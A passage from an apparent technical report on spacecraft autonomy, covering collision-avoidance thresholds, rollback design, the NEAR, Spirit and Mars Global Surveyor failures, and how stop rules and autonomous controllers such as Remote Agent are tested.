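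Hejduk and Snow also argue from debris too small to track. In a model NASA used, about 300,000 objects of at least one centimetre were in low orbit, and tracking networks followed about 25,000 of them. Operators have to accept the risk from the other 92%, so Hejduk and Snow think it inconsistent to work hard to reduce the risk from a tracked object whose position is nearly as uncertain. This is their weaker argument, because reducing some risks can still be worthwhile even if others can't be reduced. The difficulty of planning a burn from bad data is a better reason not to move by default.

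### Where operators set the limit

When Pc exceeds 1 in 10,000, several teams at the European Space Agency typically start preparing a manoeuvre, according to Oktenli. The 2026 edition of NASA's handbook on collision avoidance recommends acting at the same level, and also whenever the predicted miss distance is smaller than the two objects' combined radius. The second condition catches some direct hits that the Pc threshold would miss because of dilution. A burn should then cut Pc to about 3 in a million without raising the Pc of any other conjunction above 1 in 10,000.

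The handbook allows a limit ten times looser when an operator has too many conjunctions to handle and a collision would produce little debris. It describes 1 in 10,000 as a balance between safety and the effect on missions, so the figure reflects what operators can tolerate as well as what the data supports.

SpaceX's limit of 3 in 10 million is more than 300 times stricter. In an FCC filing, SpaceX (2026) reports that its older Starlink satellites made 65,137 manoeuvres from December 2025 to May 2026 and its newer ones 142,015, for the total of 207,152 already mentioned. That is about 36 a year for each older satellite and 46 for each newer one. Extra rules based on miss distance triggered some of these manoeuvres. Ten satellites belonging to other operators each caused more than a thousand of them. Pultarova gives 148,696 for the previous six months, so the total rose by 39%.

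SpaceX's strict limit of 3 in 10 million largely overcomes dilution. By the formula for missed hits, it would miss 0.6% of direct hits when s is a kilometre and R is 10 metres, whereas a limit of 1 in 10,000 would miss them all. At that uncertainty, Pc exceeds SpaceX's limit when the predicted miss is below 3.2 kilometres, or 3.2 standard deviations, so the rule works almost exactly like the overlap test. The disagreement over which statistic to use is therefore partly about how often operators are willing to move. Balch and colleagues are still right that no single limit on Pc gives the same protection in every conjunction, because the share of direct hits missed depends on s.

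A large fleet has more reason to be strict. If one satellite ignores ten conjunctions a year, each with a Pc of 1 in 100,000, its yearly collision risk is about 1 in 10,000. If 10,000 satellites do the same, the expected number of collisions is about one a year. Morris, Hejduk and Newman, in *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation*, caution that such sums may not match the long-run frequency of collisions, because the derivation of Pc rests on a questionable assumption. The comparison between one satellite and 10,000 is more reliable than either absolute figure.

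Understated uncertainty is also dangerous, and harder to notice. SpaceX complains that some operators publish covariances that are too optimistic, and predicted paths that differ significantly from where their satellites go. In the example, if the reported s is 50 metres but the true figure is 100, the calculated Pc is 7 in a million when it should be 7 in 10,000, a hundred times higher. SpaceX would still move its satellite, but an operator using the usual limit would not.

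### Wait, track, move or cancel

An estimate is too uncertain to act on when better data could plausibly reverse the decision. This happens when the estimate is diluted, with Pc below the limit but its peak above it, as in the last row of the first table. It also happens when the inputs are unfit for any calculation. The handbook gives the example of an object whose path the tracking service has projected further ahead than the span of measurements used to work out its orbit, and warns that acting on such data could make matters worse.

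The operator then has four choices, each with a deadline. The deadlines in the table are based on two hours to plan a burn, up to 16 to check the spacecraft's new path for other conjunctions, two to send the commands, and a burn six hours before the close approach. The 16-hour figure comes from NASA, and the other numbers are invented.

| Choice | When it fits | Last moment before the close approach |
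|---|---|---|
| Order new tracking | The estimate is diluted and the other object is poorly tracked | 36 hours, if the new measurements take 10 hours to arrive |
| Wait for routine updates | The risk will probably fade | 26 hours |
| Move by default | The question is still open and the data shows which way to go | 26 hours to start planning, 6 hours to burn |
| Cancel the planned burn | New data shows no need for it, or a danger on the new path | The last radio contact before the burn |

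NASA calls the 26-hour point the manoeuvre commitment point. The name is confusing because this is the last moment to start an action, unlike the commitment point of an orbit-insertion burn.

New tracking is usually the best choice for a diluted estimate, because it reduces the uncertainty that causes the dilution. Satcat offers operators this option, and advises moving if the peak Pc is above the limit. Moving without better data takes a much larger burn. In the example, lowering Pc to 3 in a million requires a predicted miss of about 380 metres if s is 100 metres, but about 2.3 kilometres if s is 1,000 metres.

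If the data is still not good enough to act on when the deadline passes, the safest response is again to stay on the published path and turn the satellite edge-on, although NASA says turning is generally much less effective than a burn.

Once the details of a burn are public, other operators may have planned around it. NASA advises carrying out the burn as announced unless safety requires a change, even if a more efficient option appears. An operator that wants to cancel a burn to save propellant should therefore do so before sharing the plan. After that, it should cancel only for safety and publish the corrected path immediately.

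### Does moving early save propellant?

An early burn can be smaller because the satellite has longer to drift. Shifting a satellite two kilometres along its orbit takes a velocity change of about 0.4 centimetres a second two days before the close approach, 0.8 one day before and 1.5 half a day before. Waiting from two days to one doubles the velocity change needed, so it saves propellant on average if more than half of the alerts fade in between, and most do.

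Ferrara, Schillinger Arana and colleagues (2025), in *A Markov Decision Process Framework for Early Maneuver Decisions*, trained software to choose about every eight hours whether a satellite should move or wait. A Markov decision process is a model in which the present state and the chosen action determine the odds of what happens next. Here, the state was the predicted miss distance, the uncertainty in the debris's position along its orbit, and whether the satellite had already moved. The training penalised using propellant and ending with a Pc above the limit. They compared the software with a rule that always decides 24 hours ahead.

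| Test | Policy | Total propellant | Average per manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated conjunctions | Trained software | 0.7 kg | 2.2 g |
| Simulated conjunctions | 24-hour rule | 1.1 kg | 4.7 g |
| Historical conjunctions | Trained software | 0.7 kg | 3.1 g |
| Historical conjunctions | 24-hour rule | 0.6 kg | 4.7 g |

On historical data, the software's manoeuvres used less fuel on average than those under the 24-hour rule, but more in total. Dividing the totals by the averages gives roughly 230 manoeuvres for the software and 130 for the 24-hour rule. The software moved satellites that could have stayed where they were, and the model did not count the disruption those extra burns would cause.

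Ferrara and colleagues report that their software kept collision risk as low as or lower than the 24-hour rule did. But they measured risk by whether the final Pc was above the limit, so a conjunction that ended with very poor data would have counted as safe. They also assumed that a satellite can leave its place in orbit for long periods and has chemical thrusters, although most satellites in low orbit have weaker thrusters. The results support moving early when an alert is unlikely to fade, but not as the normal policy.

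### Why an unscreened burn should wait

A burn that avoids one object can put the satellite on course for another. To guard against this, operators screen each planned burn by comparing the satellite's path afterward with the predicted paths of other objects. US Space Command runs its screenings every eight hours. A plan that arrives just too late for one may take up to 16 hours to clear, so NASA's handbook tells operators of self-steering satellites to give that much notice.

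Screening against debris works well even with old information, because debris does not change course by itself. Active satellites are harder to screen against. Hejduk, Miller and colleagues explain in *Conjunction Assessment and Deconfliction Paradigm for Co-located Satellite Constellations* that if two automated fleets share a region and each plans burns only a few hours ahead, neither can receive the other's planned burns in time. Two satellites could then steer into each other while following plans that each looked safe. Agreeing which satellite should dodge would not remove the danger, because the other might be making a routine correction at the same moment.

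An agreement between SpaceX and NASA partly addresses this problem. SpaceX moves its satellites to avoid collisions with NASA's, and NASA publishes its planned burns at least 24 hours ahead and keeps to them.

A spacecraft should therefore hold any burn until its operator has shared the new path and a current screening has cleared it. Routine corrections can always wait. For an urgent avoidance burn, the risk of waiting may be greater. In the crowded shell near 550 kilometres, a satellite that nobody dodges would go an average of 53 years before a collision, which implies a risk of about 1 in 20,000 a day on an arbitrary path. An unscreened burn would reduce the total risk if it avoided an encounter with a Pc of 1 in 1,000, and would probably increase it if the Pc were 1 in 100,000. This is only a rough guide, because it leaves out the chance that the other satellite is about to move too.

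Clearance also goes out of date. Hejduk and colleagues first planned a system that would accept only paths free of dangerous conjunctions. They dropped that requirement partly because a safe path can become dangerous when a satellite that cannot manoeuvre drifts, or when solar activity changes the drag on everything in low orbit. A stop rule should therefore give each clearance an expiry time and hold the burn if no newer screening has arrived by then. NASA also requires that the ground be able to pause or abort any automated burn.

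### Avoidance decided on board

Most flight experience with collision avoidance decided on board comes from Starlink. Hejduk and colleagues, who included SpaceX engineers, describe how it worked in 2023. About every ten minutes, each satellite recalculated its position and predicted its path over the next 48 hours. If it was going to drift out of its assigned place, it planned a correction. It then checked the planned path against data the ground had sent about nearby objects. SpaceX asked for screening across an unusually large volume of space so that the data also covered objects the satellite might meet after a manoeuvre.

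The software could revise routine burns until 12 hours before they were due. After that, only its collision-avoidance part could change the plan. For satellites that were climbing or descending, the limit was three hours. The satellite sent the plan to the ground at the next reasonable opportunity, so other operators might not learn of a burn until a few hours before it happened.

More than 200,000 manoeuvres in six months show that the method can run at scale, but not how good its decisions are. Hejduk and Snow point out that once a satellite has moved, nobody can observe what would have happened if it had stayed. If the collision risk before each manoeuvre had been exactly 3 in 10 million, the manoeuvres together would have prevented 0.06 collisions on average. If the average risk had been 1 in 100,000, they would have prevented about two. SpaceX's published totals do not include the figures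 needed to tell these cases apart.

NASA's Starling mission, a group of four small satellites, was meant to test the harder case of two automated fleets in the same region. Their orbit brought them close to Starlink satellites, and their onboard software could calculate Pc and plan an avoidance burn. A new ground system would screen each submitted path in under a minute, rather than the hours the existing service took, and let either operator claim responsibility for moving.

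Hejduk and colleagues wrote before the experiment, which was due to run from January to September 2024, so they describe its design but not its results. The team planned to lower the limit for action far below the usual level so that harmless conjunctions would trigger the software, while people who could switch it off watched. Any conjunction with a Pc above the usual limits would go to human operators. This was a sensible way to protect the satellites, but it meant the experiment could test how the software exchanged plans and chose burns, not how it would handle a dangerous conjunction with poor data.

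## What happens when rollback fails?

A rollback returns a spacecraft to an earlier software version, configuration or operating state that is known to work. Many halts rely on one, with the spacecraft restarting its computer, reloading default settings or switching to a backup unit. The rollback fails if the earlier state contains the same fault, or no longer suits a spacecraft that has since moved, aged or used fuel. An operator who regrets an avoidance burn can correct the software that chose it, but the satellite stays in its new orbit until another burn moves it.

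### What a rollback can bring back

| What changed | What can bring it back | What stays lost |
|---|---|---|
| Software version | Loading the older copy | Working time |
| A setting, such as a pointing limit | Writing the old value | Whatever the craft did under the wrong value |
| A stored command sequence | Reloading it | The effects of commands that have already run |
| Orbit | Another burn | Propellant and time |
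| Spin | Reaction wheels, magnetic torque rods or thrusters | Propellant, if thrusters do the work |
| Propellant, a fired pyrotechnic (a one-shot explosive charge, for instance to cut a bolt), a released object | Nothing | All of it |

Strictly, no thruster firing is reversible, because the propellant has gone. A designer can still treat a manoeuvre as recoverable if the tanks hold enough to undo it and finish the mission:

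propellant after the manoeuvre − propellant to undo it ≥ propellant the mission still needs

Suppose a satellite has 10 kilograms of propellant and needs 7 for the rest of its mission. As in the earlier example, undoing a shift along the orbit takes three times the propellant used to make it. A manoeuvre that uses half a kilogram is recoverable, because a full correction leaves 8 kilograms, but one that uses a whole kilogram is not, because only 6 would remain.

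### Why the fallback has to be on board already

A small satellite's radio link is usually too slow to replace failed software quickly. Thummala and colleagues take a link of 9.6 kilobits a second and 600 seconds of contact a day:

9,600 × 600 / 8 = 720,000 bytes a day

At that rate, a 20-megabyte software image (a complete copy of the flight software) takes about 28 days to send, even if the link carries nothing else. A spacecraft whose new software will not start may also be unable to receive the old version.

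Faster links help only with small files. *SateLight* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) assumes 200 kilobits a second, which would carry the same image in two ten-minute passes. But the largest application package tested, at 2.3 gigabytes, would take about 26 hours to send, or a month at five passes a day. The SateLight system avoids this by sending only the parts that have changed. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) points out that this does not solve the problem for large AI models, because even the differences between two versions can be too big for a kilobit link.

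The usual answer is to carry two images in separate banks of memory and put a new version into service in stages:

1. The operator uploads the new version to the spare bank while the old one keeps running.
2. The spacecraft calculates a checksum, a short number that changes if the file does, and compares it with the operator's.
3. The spacecraft restarts from the new version on trial, and a rollback timer starts counting down.
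4. If the operator confirms the new version in time, it becomes the default. Otherwise the spacecraft restarts from the old one.

If the new version breaks the radio, no confirmation arrives and the old version returns without any command.

The operator needs one pass to collect telemetry and another to confirm the software. With one pass a day, the rollback timer has to run for about three days to allow for a missed pass. Faulty software can drain the battery in hours, so limits on battery charge and pointing should trigger the rollback before the timer expires.

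The timer should run on hardware that the new software does not control. The satellite in *Learning in Orbit* has a separate microcontroller that can make the main payload computer restore its files from a snapshot dating from launch. Doing so would also remove the model the satellite trained in orbit, unless engineers had saved a copy elsewhere. Thummala and colleagues note that dual images and rollback timers take up scarce memory and add complexity, and that cheaper spacecraft often lack them.

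### Software that runs but is wrong

A rollback also needs a trigger. Wen and colleagues built a system that packages each application in layers, with the updated version on top. When a program ends with an error code, the system returns to the last stable layer without needing to contact the ground. This catches crashes, but not a program that calculates the wrong answer and finishes normally.

*Learning in Orbit* describes failed attempts to keep a satellite pointed at the Moon. In the first, the code crashed. In several later attempts it ran, but somebody had accidentally set a control value to 2, so the satellite turned twice as far as it should and swung back and forth. An error code would have exposed only the first failure. To catch the others, a monitor would have had to measure whether the Moon was getting closer to the centre of the picture.

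Wen and colleagues tested their update process on a satellite in orbit, but only with harmless edits, such as changes to comments and unused variables. The tests are good evidence that updates arrive intact but little evidence that the satellite would detect a bad one. Their applications also store no data from earlier work, so an older version can take over immediately. Flight software does store such data, and if a new version converts it to a new format, the old version may be unable to read it.

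### Keys and counters must not go back

A rollback can also undo a security fix. If the cryptographic keys are stored in the same memory bank as the software, restoring an older image brings back the older keys, including any that the operator replaced because they had leaked.

Restoring an old copy of the replay counter lowers it, as a flipped bit can, so the spacecraft refuses genuine commands and accepts old recordings. An attacker who had recorded every command since the copy was made could replay them all in order.

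Thummala and colleagues also apply their rule against unauthenticated restarts to configuration rollbacks. The simplest way to meet it is to keep the keys, the counter and the authentication setting in memory that a rollback cannot write to. Engineers then have to test that the older software works with the newer keys. They should also withdraw old versions with known security flaws, or an attacker could provoke a rollback to exploit them.

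### NEAR and the abort that used up its fuel

The asteroid probe NEAR had a working fallback computer but still lost much of its fuel. *The NEAR Rendezvous Burn Anomaly of December 1998* (NEAR Anomaly Review Board, 1999) reconstructs what happened from fragments of data left in the probe's processors.

On 20 December 1998, NEAR began a planned 15-minute burn, the first of four that would match its speed to that of the asteroid Eros. As the main engine started, it jolted the craft sideways at probably more than 0.15 metres per second squared. The limit was 0.10, and the software, which averaged only four readings taken a hundredth of a second apart, ended the burn within a fraction of a second.

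The engine had caused a similar jolt on its only previous firing, in 1997. Santo (2002), NEAR's system engineer, recalls in *NEAR Spacecraft Flight System Performance* that the team mistook the reading for a measurement error. Santo calls it luck that the jolt stayed under the limit then, when the craft was 10% heavier. Weight can explain only part of the difference, because the same push on a craft 10% heavier would still have produced about 0.14. Blanking the sensor during start-up would have prevented the false alarm.

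The abort need not have been serious, because the team had loaded a second burn for the next day. But the script that ran after an abort was missing the command to return control of NEAR's pointing from the thrusters to the reaction wheels. The 1997 script had contained that command. The board could not establish when or why it disappeared, although the team had moved some older scripts by hand into a new software tool between the 1997 burn and this one.

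| Time after the abort | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | NEAR starts turning towards its safe orientation, using its larger thrusters |
| 24 seconds | The script cuts power to the thrusters, and the wheels take over but cannot stop the turn in time |
| 37 seconds | The ground loses the signal |
| 38 minutes | NEAR begins its first momentum dump, a thruster firing meant to remove excess spin |
| 43 minutes | A second dump begins |
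| About 48 minutes | The software switches to the backup control unit |
| 59 minutes | Low voltage shuts off the data recorder, which loses its contents |
| About 8.5 hours | The last dump begins |
| 27 hours | The ground hears from NEAR again |

With the thrusters' power cut, the software used the reaction wheels instead, which hid the missing command. The thrusters had to be switched back on for the momentum dump, and they stayed powered for a few seconds after it ended. During those seconds, the software fired them to turn NEAR back towards the Sun, which added so much spin that a second dump began immediately.

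The second dump ran past its 300-second limit, which triggered a rule that started the backup control unit. The restart rolled the settings back to their defaults, including control by the wheels, and so repaired the effect of the missing command. In the board's simulations, NEAR then recovered quickly unless engineers introduced another fault.

In flight, the dumps continued. The software switched between the two control units whenever a dump lasted too long. After five switches, a rule designed to prevent endless switching left the backup unit in control, and the software stopped limiting how long a dump could last. Eight more dumps followed over the next seven hours, the longest lasting more than 1,000 seconds. The board thinks most of the fuel loss happened in this period.

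In total, NEAR made 15 dumps and lost 29 kilograms of fuel, enough to change its speed by 96 metres a second. It had launched with a margin of 138 metres a second. It eventually steadied itself in its lowest safe mode with a full battery, and flew past Eros on 23 December. A make-up burn on 3 January 1999 put it on course to reach the asteroid in February 2000, 13 months late, with about a third of the fuel it would otherwise have had. According to Santo, the thrusters that had fired during the anomaly were less efficient for the rest of the mission.

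The board ran more than 128 simulations, using replicas of the flight computers, but never reproduced the whole sequence. The simulations matched events fairly well up to about 47 minutes. After that, the closest match came from assuming that the gyroscopes had entered a coarse mode meant for fast rotation, with seven to ten times the noise measured on NEAR's own gyroscopes while the craft was steady. All three gyroscopes were in that mode when contact returned. But the simulated craft settled only when engineers turned the noise down by hand, whereas the real one had settled by itself. The board found no evidence of a hardware failure. It did find 17 software errors, which could explain some but not all of the delay.

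The missing command is better understood. The team had simulated the burn on the replica computers, but not an abort. When engineers simulated the abort afterwards, the error appeared every time. The board concluded that without this error, NEAR could probably have used one of the backup burns and entered orbit on schedule.

### Spirit's reboot loop

NASA's Mars rover Spirit alternated between two copies of its flight software, but both opened the same damaging set of files. Reeves and Neilson explain in *The Mars Rover Spirit FLASH Anomaly* how this trapped the rover in January 2004, 18 Martian days after landing.

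Spirit stored its data files in flash memory, which keeps its contents when the power is off. At each start, the software built an index of those files in its working memory. Because of a design flaw, the index also kept space for deleted files, so it grew with the largest number of files that had ever existed. Once the index used all the spare memory, the next request for more froze the program that was writing a file. A health monitor detected the frozen program and restarted the computer. The software then rebuilt the same index and ran out of memory again.

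The software waited 15 minutes before one restart, 15 before the next and 60 before the third, then repeated the pattern, to give people time to intervene. That allows 48 restarts a day. The rover also couldn't shut down, because the frozen program held a lock that the shutdown procedure needed. Spirit stayed on overnight and drained its batteries until a separate circuit disconnected them. *Rover Has Spirit but Not Enough Memory*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports more than 130 restarts before controllers regained control.

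The engineers used a command that the hardware decodes without the software. It made the software ignore the flash memory at the next start and create a small, empty file system in working memory instead. They called this crippled mode. The setting was lost whenever the power went off, so they had to send the command again each Martian morning until they had erased and rebuilt the flash memory.

In April 2004, engineers changed the software to enter crippled mode automatically after repeated restarts, and to stop waiting for the flash memory after a fixed time when shutting down. Reeves and Neilson write that the mission might well have been lost without crippled mode.

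### Mars Global Surveyor's corrupted fallback

After Mars Global Surveyor had been working for ten years, operators damaged its emergency settings while trying to tidy them up. The fullest account is NASA's *Mars Global Surveyor (MGS) Spacecraft Loss of Contact* (2007), a preliminary report by an internal board.

The orbiter had two control systems, and operators meant to keep their settings identical. In September 2005, they updated the direction in which the main antenna would point in an emergency. They entered the value for the two systems at different times, with slightly different precision. The difference had no practical effect, but operators found it in a later memory readout and sent a correction in June 2006. The correction used the wrong memory addresses, so it corrupted the emergency antenna direction and removed the limits on how far the solar arrays could turn.

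Nothing happened for five months, until a routine command on 2 November drove one array against its mechanical stop. The fault protection wrongly flagged the array as stuck and put the orbiter into its emergency mode, in an orientation that exposed a battery to direct sunlight. The battery overheated, and the software misclassified the heat as overcharging and stopped charging that battery. The other battery could not carry the full load alone.

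The orbiter was correctly oriented for communicating with Earth, but its antenna pointed elsewhere, so controllers could not see the problem or correct it. NASA's *Report Reveals Likely Causes of Mars Spacecraft Loss* estimates that the batteries ran down within 11 hours. The board found that the team had followed its procedures, but that these were inadequate to catch the errors.

### Four rules and how they would have fared

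The three cases suggest four stop rules, though no single rule would have prevented all three failures.

| Rule | NEAR | Spirit | Mars Global Surveyor |
|---|---|---|---|
| No irreversible step without a tested fallback | Would have delayed the burn | Does not apply | Helps only if it covers changes to the fallback |
| A limit on retries | NEAR had one, but it removed a safeguard | Would have ended the loop | Does not apply |
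| A check that the restored state is the intended one | Would have found the wrong control setting | Helps only if it tests free memory | Would have found the wrong addresses |
| A last state that needs no further decisions | Might have saved fuel | Helped save the rover | Would probably have kept it in contact |

**No irreversible step should begin without a tested fallback.** A fallback counts as tested only if engineers have run it from the state in which it would start, with the software and settings now on board. NEAR's engineers had tested burn aborts before launch, but with earlier versions of the control software. Under this rule, they would have delayed the burn until they had simulated an abort with the new script. The delay would have done little harm, since the team had planned backup dates.

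The operators of Mars Global Surveyor changed a setting that they could have changed back, but it was part of the emergency mode, the fallback for everything else the orbiter did. Operators should therefore retest the fallback after any change to it, before allowing an action that might need it. They can also reasonably leave a harmless mismatch alone if correcting it requires writing directly to memory.

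A few failed restarts are strong evidence that restarting will not work, which is a reason to limit retries. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90% of faults are temporary, and that a restart clears a temporary fault nine times in ten but never clears a permanent one. After one failed restart, the chance that the fault is permanent rises from 10% to 53%. After two it is 92%, and after three it is 99%. Spirit's software could have tried something different after the third restart instead of restarting more than a hundred more times.

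NEAR's limit of five switches was sensible, but reaching it gave the software more freedom to fire thrusters. Reaching a retry limit should put the spacecraft in a more restricted state, and there should also be a cap on what the retries consume. NEAR's dumps lasted about 7,910 seconds altogether and used roughly 3.7 grams of fuel a second, so a 900-second cap would have held the loss to about 3.3 kilograms.

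Permanently banning thruster use at that point could have left NEAR tumbling without sunlight, as it did Lewis. Rationing it would be safer. Allowing one more dump of up to 300 seconds every two hours would have brought total propellant use to about 8 kilograms by the time the dumps ended. It is not known whether NEAR would have kept enough power between rationed dumps, although it actually went more than 90 minutes between groups of dumps.

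A rollback needs a check that the restored state is the intended one. A checksum shows that a file is intact, but not that it is the right file for the current situation. In February 1999, one of NEAR's computers restarted unexpectedly and loaded orbit data that operators had not kept up to date. The computer calculated the wrong direction for the Sun, and the spacecraft dropped into a lower safe mode.

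The software should compare every restored setting with a list from the operator, then measure whether the spacecraft behaves as expected. On NEAR, this comparison would have shown that the thrusters still controlled the pointing. The board noted that the pointing software did not output the data that the fault-protection rules would have needed to detect this error. For Mars Global Surveyor, reading back the whole memory after the June upload would have shown two unexpected changes and the original mismatch still in place, with five months left to fix them. Spirit would have passed a comparison of files and settings, because both software copies were the ones its engineers intended, but a test of free memory after opening the file system would have caught its fault.

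The last fallback should be a state that needs no further decisions, and each fallback should rely on fewer parts than the one before it. If two software images each have an independent 1 in 100 chance of failing, both will fail 1 time in 10,000. If a part they share, such as the file system on the Spirit rover, also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of disabling both, the risk of losing both is about 11 times as high.

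Spirit's final protection worked because it was simple. A circuit disconnected the drained batteries, the clock kept running, and the rover woke when its solar panels produced enough current. Even NEAR's lowest safe mode passed control between several computers. The review board advised later missions to use simpler modes and suggested that analogue circuits might be better than software.

Mars Global Surveyor's emergency mode relied on a stored antenna direction and a correct diagnosis of the battery. A last-resort state would be safer if routine uploads could not change its settings, its orientation kept every battery within its temperature limits, and its antenna beam were wide enough to reach Earth without a stored angle. Such a link can be very slow. Spirit sent 10 bits a second in its fault configuration, which was enough for engineers to learn that the rover was still trying to make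 contact.

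## How are stop rules tested, and what do the tests show?

A stop rule can halt a spacecraft needlessly or fail to halt it when it should. A test has to look for both errors, because a rule can avoid one of them entirely by always triggering or never triggering. Reducing one error often increases the other. For example, requiring a warning sign to persist longer before the rule triggers reduces needless halts but makes the rule more likely to miss a real danger.

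The Cygnus XL cargo craft's main engine shut down early and unnecessarily during two burns on the way to the International Space Station in September 2025. NASA attributes this to a "conservative safeguard" in the software settings. Engineers made the engine's fault detection less sensitive, according to Spaceflight Now's *NG-23*, and the craft arrived a day late.

Before SpaceX's Dragon capsule first flew to the station in 2012, NASA and its partners wanted proof that the capsule would respond if controllers ordered it to stop, while SpaceX was concerned that it might abort unnecessarily (Davis 2012, *SpaceX set to launch COTS 2 flight this Saturday*).

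Long periods of ordinary operation reveal needless halts but provide little evidence about missed ones. If a hazard arises once in 1,000 runs, 3,000 ordinary runs will test the response about three times. To test it properly, engineers have to create the hazard on purpose, a method called fault injection.

### From simulation to orbit

Engineers start with tests that are cheap and unrealistic, and move towards ones that are realistic and scarce.

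| Test | What is real | What it is good at finding |
|---|---|---|
| Simple simulation | Nothing | Bad logic and rare combinations of conditions |
| Detailed simulation | Nothing, but the model represents a particular spacecraft | Unexpected interactions, such as wheels reaching their limits |
| Processor in the loop | The flight computer | Software that runs too slowly or sends wrong messages |
| Hardware in the loop | The computer plus control boards, wheels or sensors | Faulty connections and differences between real parts and their models |
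| Robotic emulation | The motion of mock-ups on robot arms, drones or air bearings | Trouble with cameras and noisy measurements |
| Flight | Everything | Whatever the models left out |

These tests should be closed-loop, with the software's commands changing the simulated spacecraft and the spacecraft's new state becoming the software's next input. Replaying recorded data shows that the code runs, but not what its decisions lead to. The thruster limit on the Lewis satellite would have passed a replay test because the software responded to excessive thruster firing as its designers wanted, but the way the satellite moved afterwards caused the damage.

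Realistic tests are slow. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) describes the testing of Remote Agent, an AI program that briefly ran NASA's Deep Space 1 probe in 1999. The team could run only ten tests in four weeks on one of the best ground replicas, while its cheapest simulator ran seven times faster than real time. The team therefore tried hundreds of variations on the simulator, ran the six most likely or most serious abnormal cases on a better replica, and used the best replicas mainly for normal operation. This was a sensible use of scarce equipment, but it meant that the rare cases got the least realistic tests.

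### A neural network from the laboratory to orbit

*A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* follows one controller through most of these steps. A neural network chose the directions a six-unit CubeSat should turn to, and the satellite's existing control system carried out the turns. The network had to keep a sensor within 30 degrees of a target direction and at least 45 degrees away from the Sun.

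The team ran thousands of simple simulations, some of them to search for conditions that would make the network fail, and then ran more detailed ones. They then ran ten tests with the flight computer and eight with a twin of the satellite's control board. They skipped robotic emulation because the network did not interpret images or other sensor data.

The flight-computer tests showed that the network was sending new directions too often for the satellite to settle between turns, so the team slowed the network down. The tests also exposed an error in how the software calculated the directions. Missing such an error would be a serious failure for a stop rule, because the satellite can follow a wrong direction perfectly and still pass every check on how well it follows directions.

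When the team reran the ground tests from the real starting conditions, the results usually matched the satellite's orientation in orbit to within five degrees. The largest differences came as the satellite settled after big turns. This is good evidence that the models were accurate, at least for a healthy satellite.

The team also tested a watchdog, a program that estimates how well a controller is about to perform. The watchdog, BetterNet, is a statistical model that uses the activity inside the neural network to estimate the chance that the network will meet both pointing requirements. The team fitted it to simulations and then applied it to the flight data. Its estimate began to fall at about 900 seconds, nearly six minutes before the satellite first missed the 30-degree requirement at about 1,250 seconds.

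The satellite missed the requirement because the network was correctly turning the sensor away from the Sun. If the target is θ degrees from the Sun, the sensor must stay at least 45 − θ degrees from the target to obey the Sun rule, so no controller can meet both requirements once θ falls below 15. A rule that halted the network at 900 seconds would have replaced a properly working controller with a backup that faced the same conflict.

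BetterNet may still be useful for signalling that an observation is about to be interrupted, although the Sun's path is predictable and a short formula could give similar warning. To judge whether it should trigger a halt, the team would need to know how often its estimate falls when nothing is wrong and how often it stays high before a real failure, and one event cannot show either. They would also have to choose in advance how far the estimate must fall to trigger a halt, whereas here they identified the start of the decline on a graph.

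The ground tests did not include injected faults, such as a broken wheel or a bad sensor, and the team left the performance of the guardrails to a later paper. The published results therefore provide much more evidence about the controller than about the parts that would stop it.

### How much a few clean tests can support

If a system fails in a fraction p of its runs, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest failure rate that n clean runs leave open at 95% confidence:

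p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Clean runs in a row | Failure rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Even if all eight hardware tests of the CubeSat's controller had succeeded, its failure rate could still have been as high as 31%, at 95% confidence. Ten clean processor tests would allow a rate of up to 26%, and not all the processor tests were clean. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is no higher than one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs without a failure, or about 4,700 runs if one fails. At Remote Agent's pace of ten tests in four weeks, 3,000 runs would take 23 years.

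Thousands of simulations do not fill this gap, because they only provide evidence about faults that the simulation can represent. Suppose a team has 3,000 clean simulated runs and eight clean hardware runs. The simulations support a failure rate below 0.1% for faults in the modelled behaviour. For faults the model leaves out, like the thruster imbalance on Lewis, the team has only the eight hardware runs as evidence.

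A few tests are much better at finding common faults than rare ones. A fault that appears half the time has a 99.6% chance of showing up at least once in eight runs. A single simulated abort before the burn would have exposed NEAR's missing command. A few realistic tests are therefore well worth running, as long as nobody treats them as evidence about rare failures.

The calculation also assumes that the software stays the same. Every fix creates a new version, so strictly the count starts again. Remote Agent's managers faced this problem as the flight approached. They refused 18 of 66 requests to change the software, including six of the last ten. Often they chose to fly with a known bug and a flight plan that would not trigger it, because they no longer had time to retest a corrected version.

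Missed faults and needless halts need to be measured separately. If engineers inject 59 faults and the rule halts the spacecraft every time, they can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of faults like those. Needless halts are usefully measured over time, and three years of healthy operation without one support a rate below one a year.

### The deadlock on Deep Space 1

Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1 on 17 May 1999. It received goals from the ground, made its own plans, carried them out and diagnosed faults. The team had prepared a two-day test that included a camera switch that appeared to be stuck. They simulated that fault in the data Remote Agent received, so they could test its response without breaking anything.

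Remote Agent worked for about 20 hours and replanned correctly around the stuck switch. At about 7 a.m. on 18 May, the team noticed that Remote Agent had not switched off the ion engine as planned. The part of the program that issued commands had frozen, although the rest of the program and the spacecraft were healthy.

Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, explain the cause. Two tasks in the program took turns, each waiting for a signal from the other. Before going to sleep, the first task checked a counter to see whether a new signal had arrived:

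1. The first task checked the counter and found nothing new.
2. Before it could go to sleep, the second task sent its signal.
3. The first task went to sleep, having missed the signal.
4. The second task waited for a reply that the first would now never send.

The programmers could have prevented this deadlock by making the check and the sleep a single step that no other task could interrupt.

The deadlock had never happened in thousands of chances on the ground, or in more than 300 hours of testing on a replica of the flight system. It could happen only if the signal arrived in a tiny gap between two instructions, and the timing depended on what else the computer was doing. The testers couldn't control that timing, so repeating a scenario was a poor way to find the error. Thousands of clean runs also leave more risk than they seem to. If a 1 in 1,000 chance of freezing remained each time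 the tasks exchanged signals, the chance over 100 exchanges would be almost 10%.

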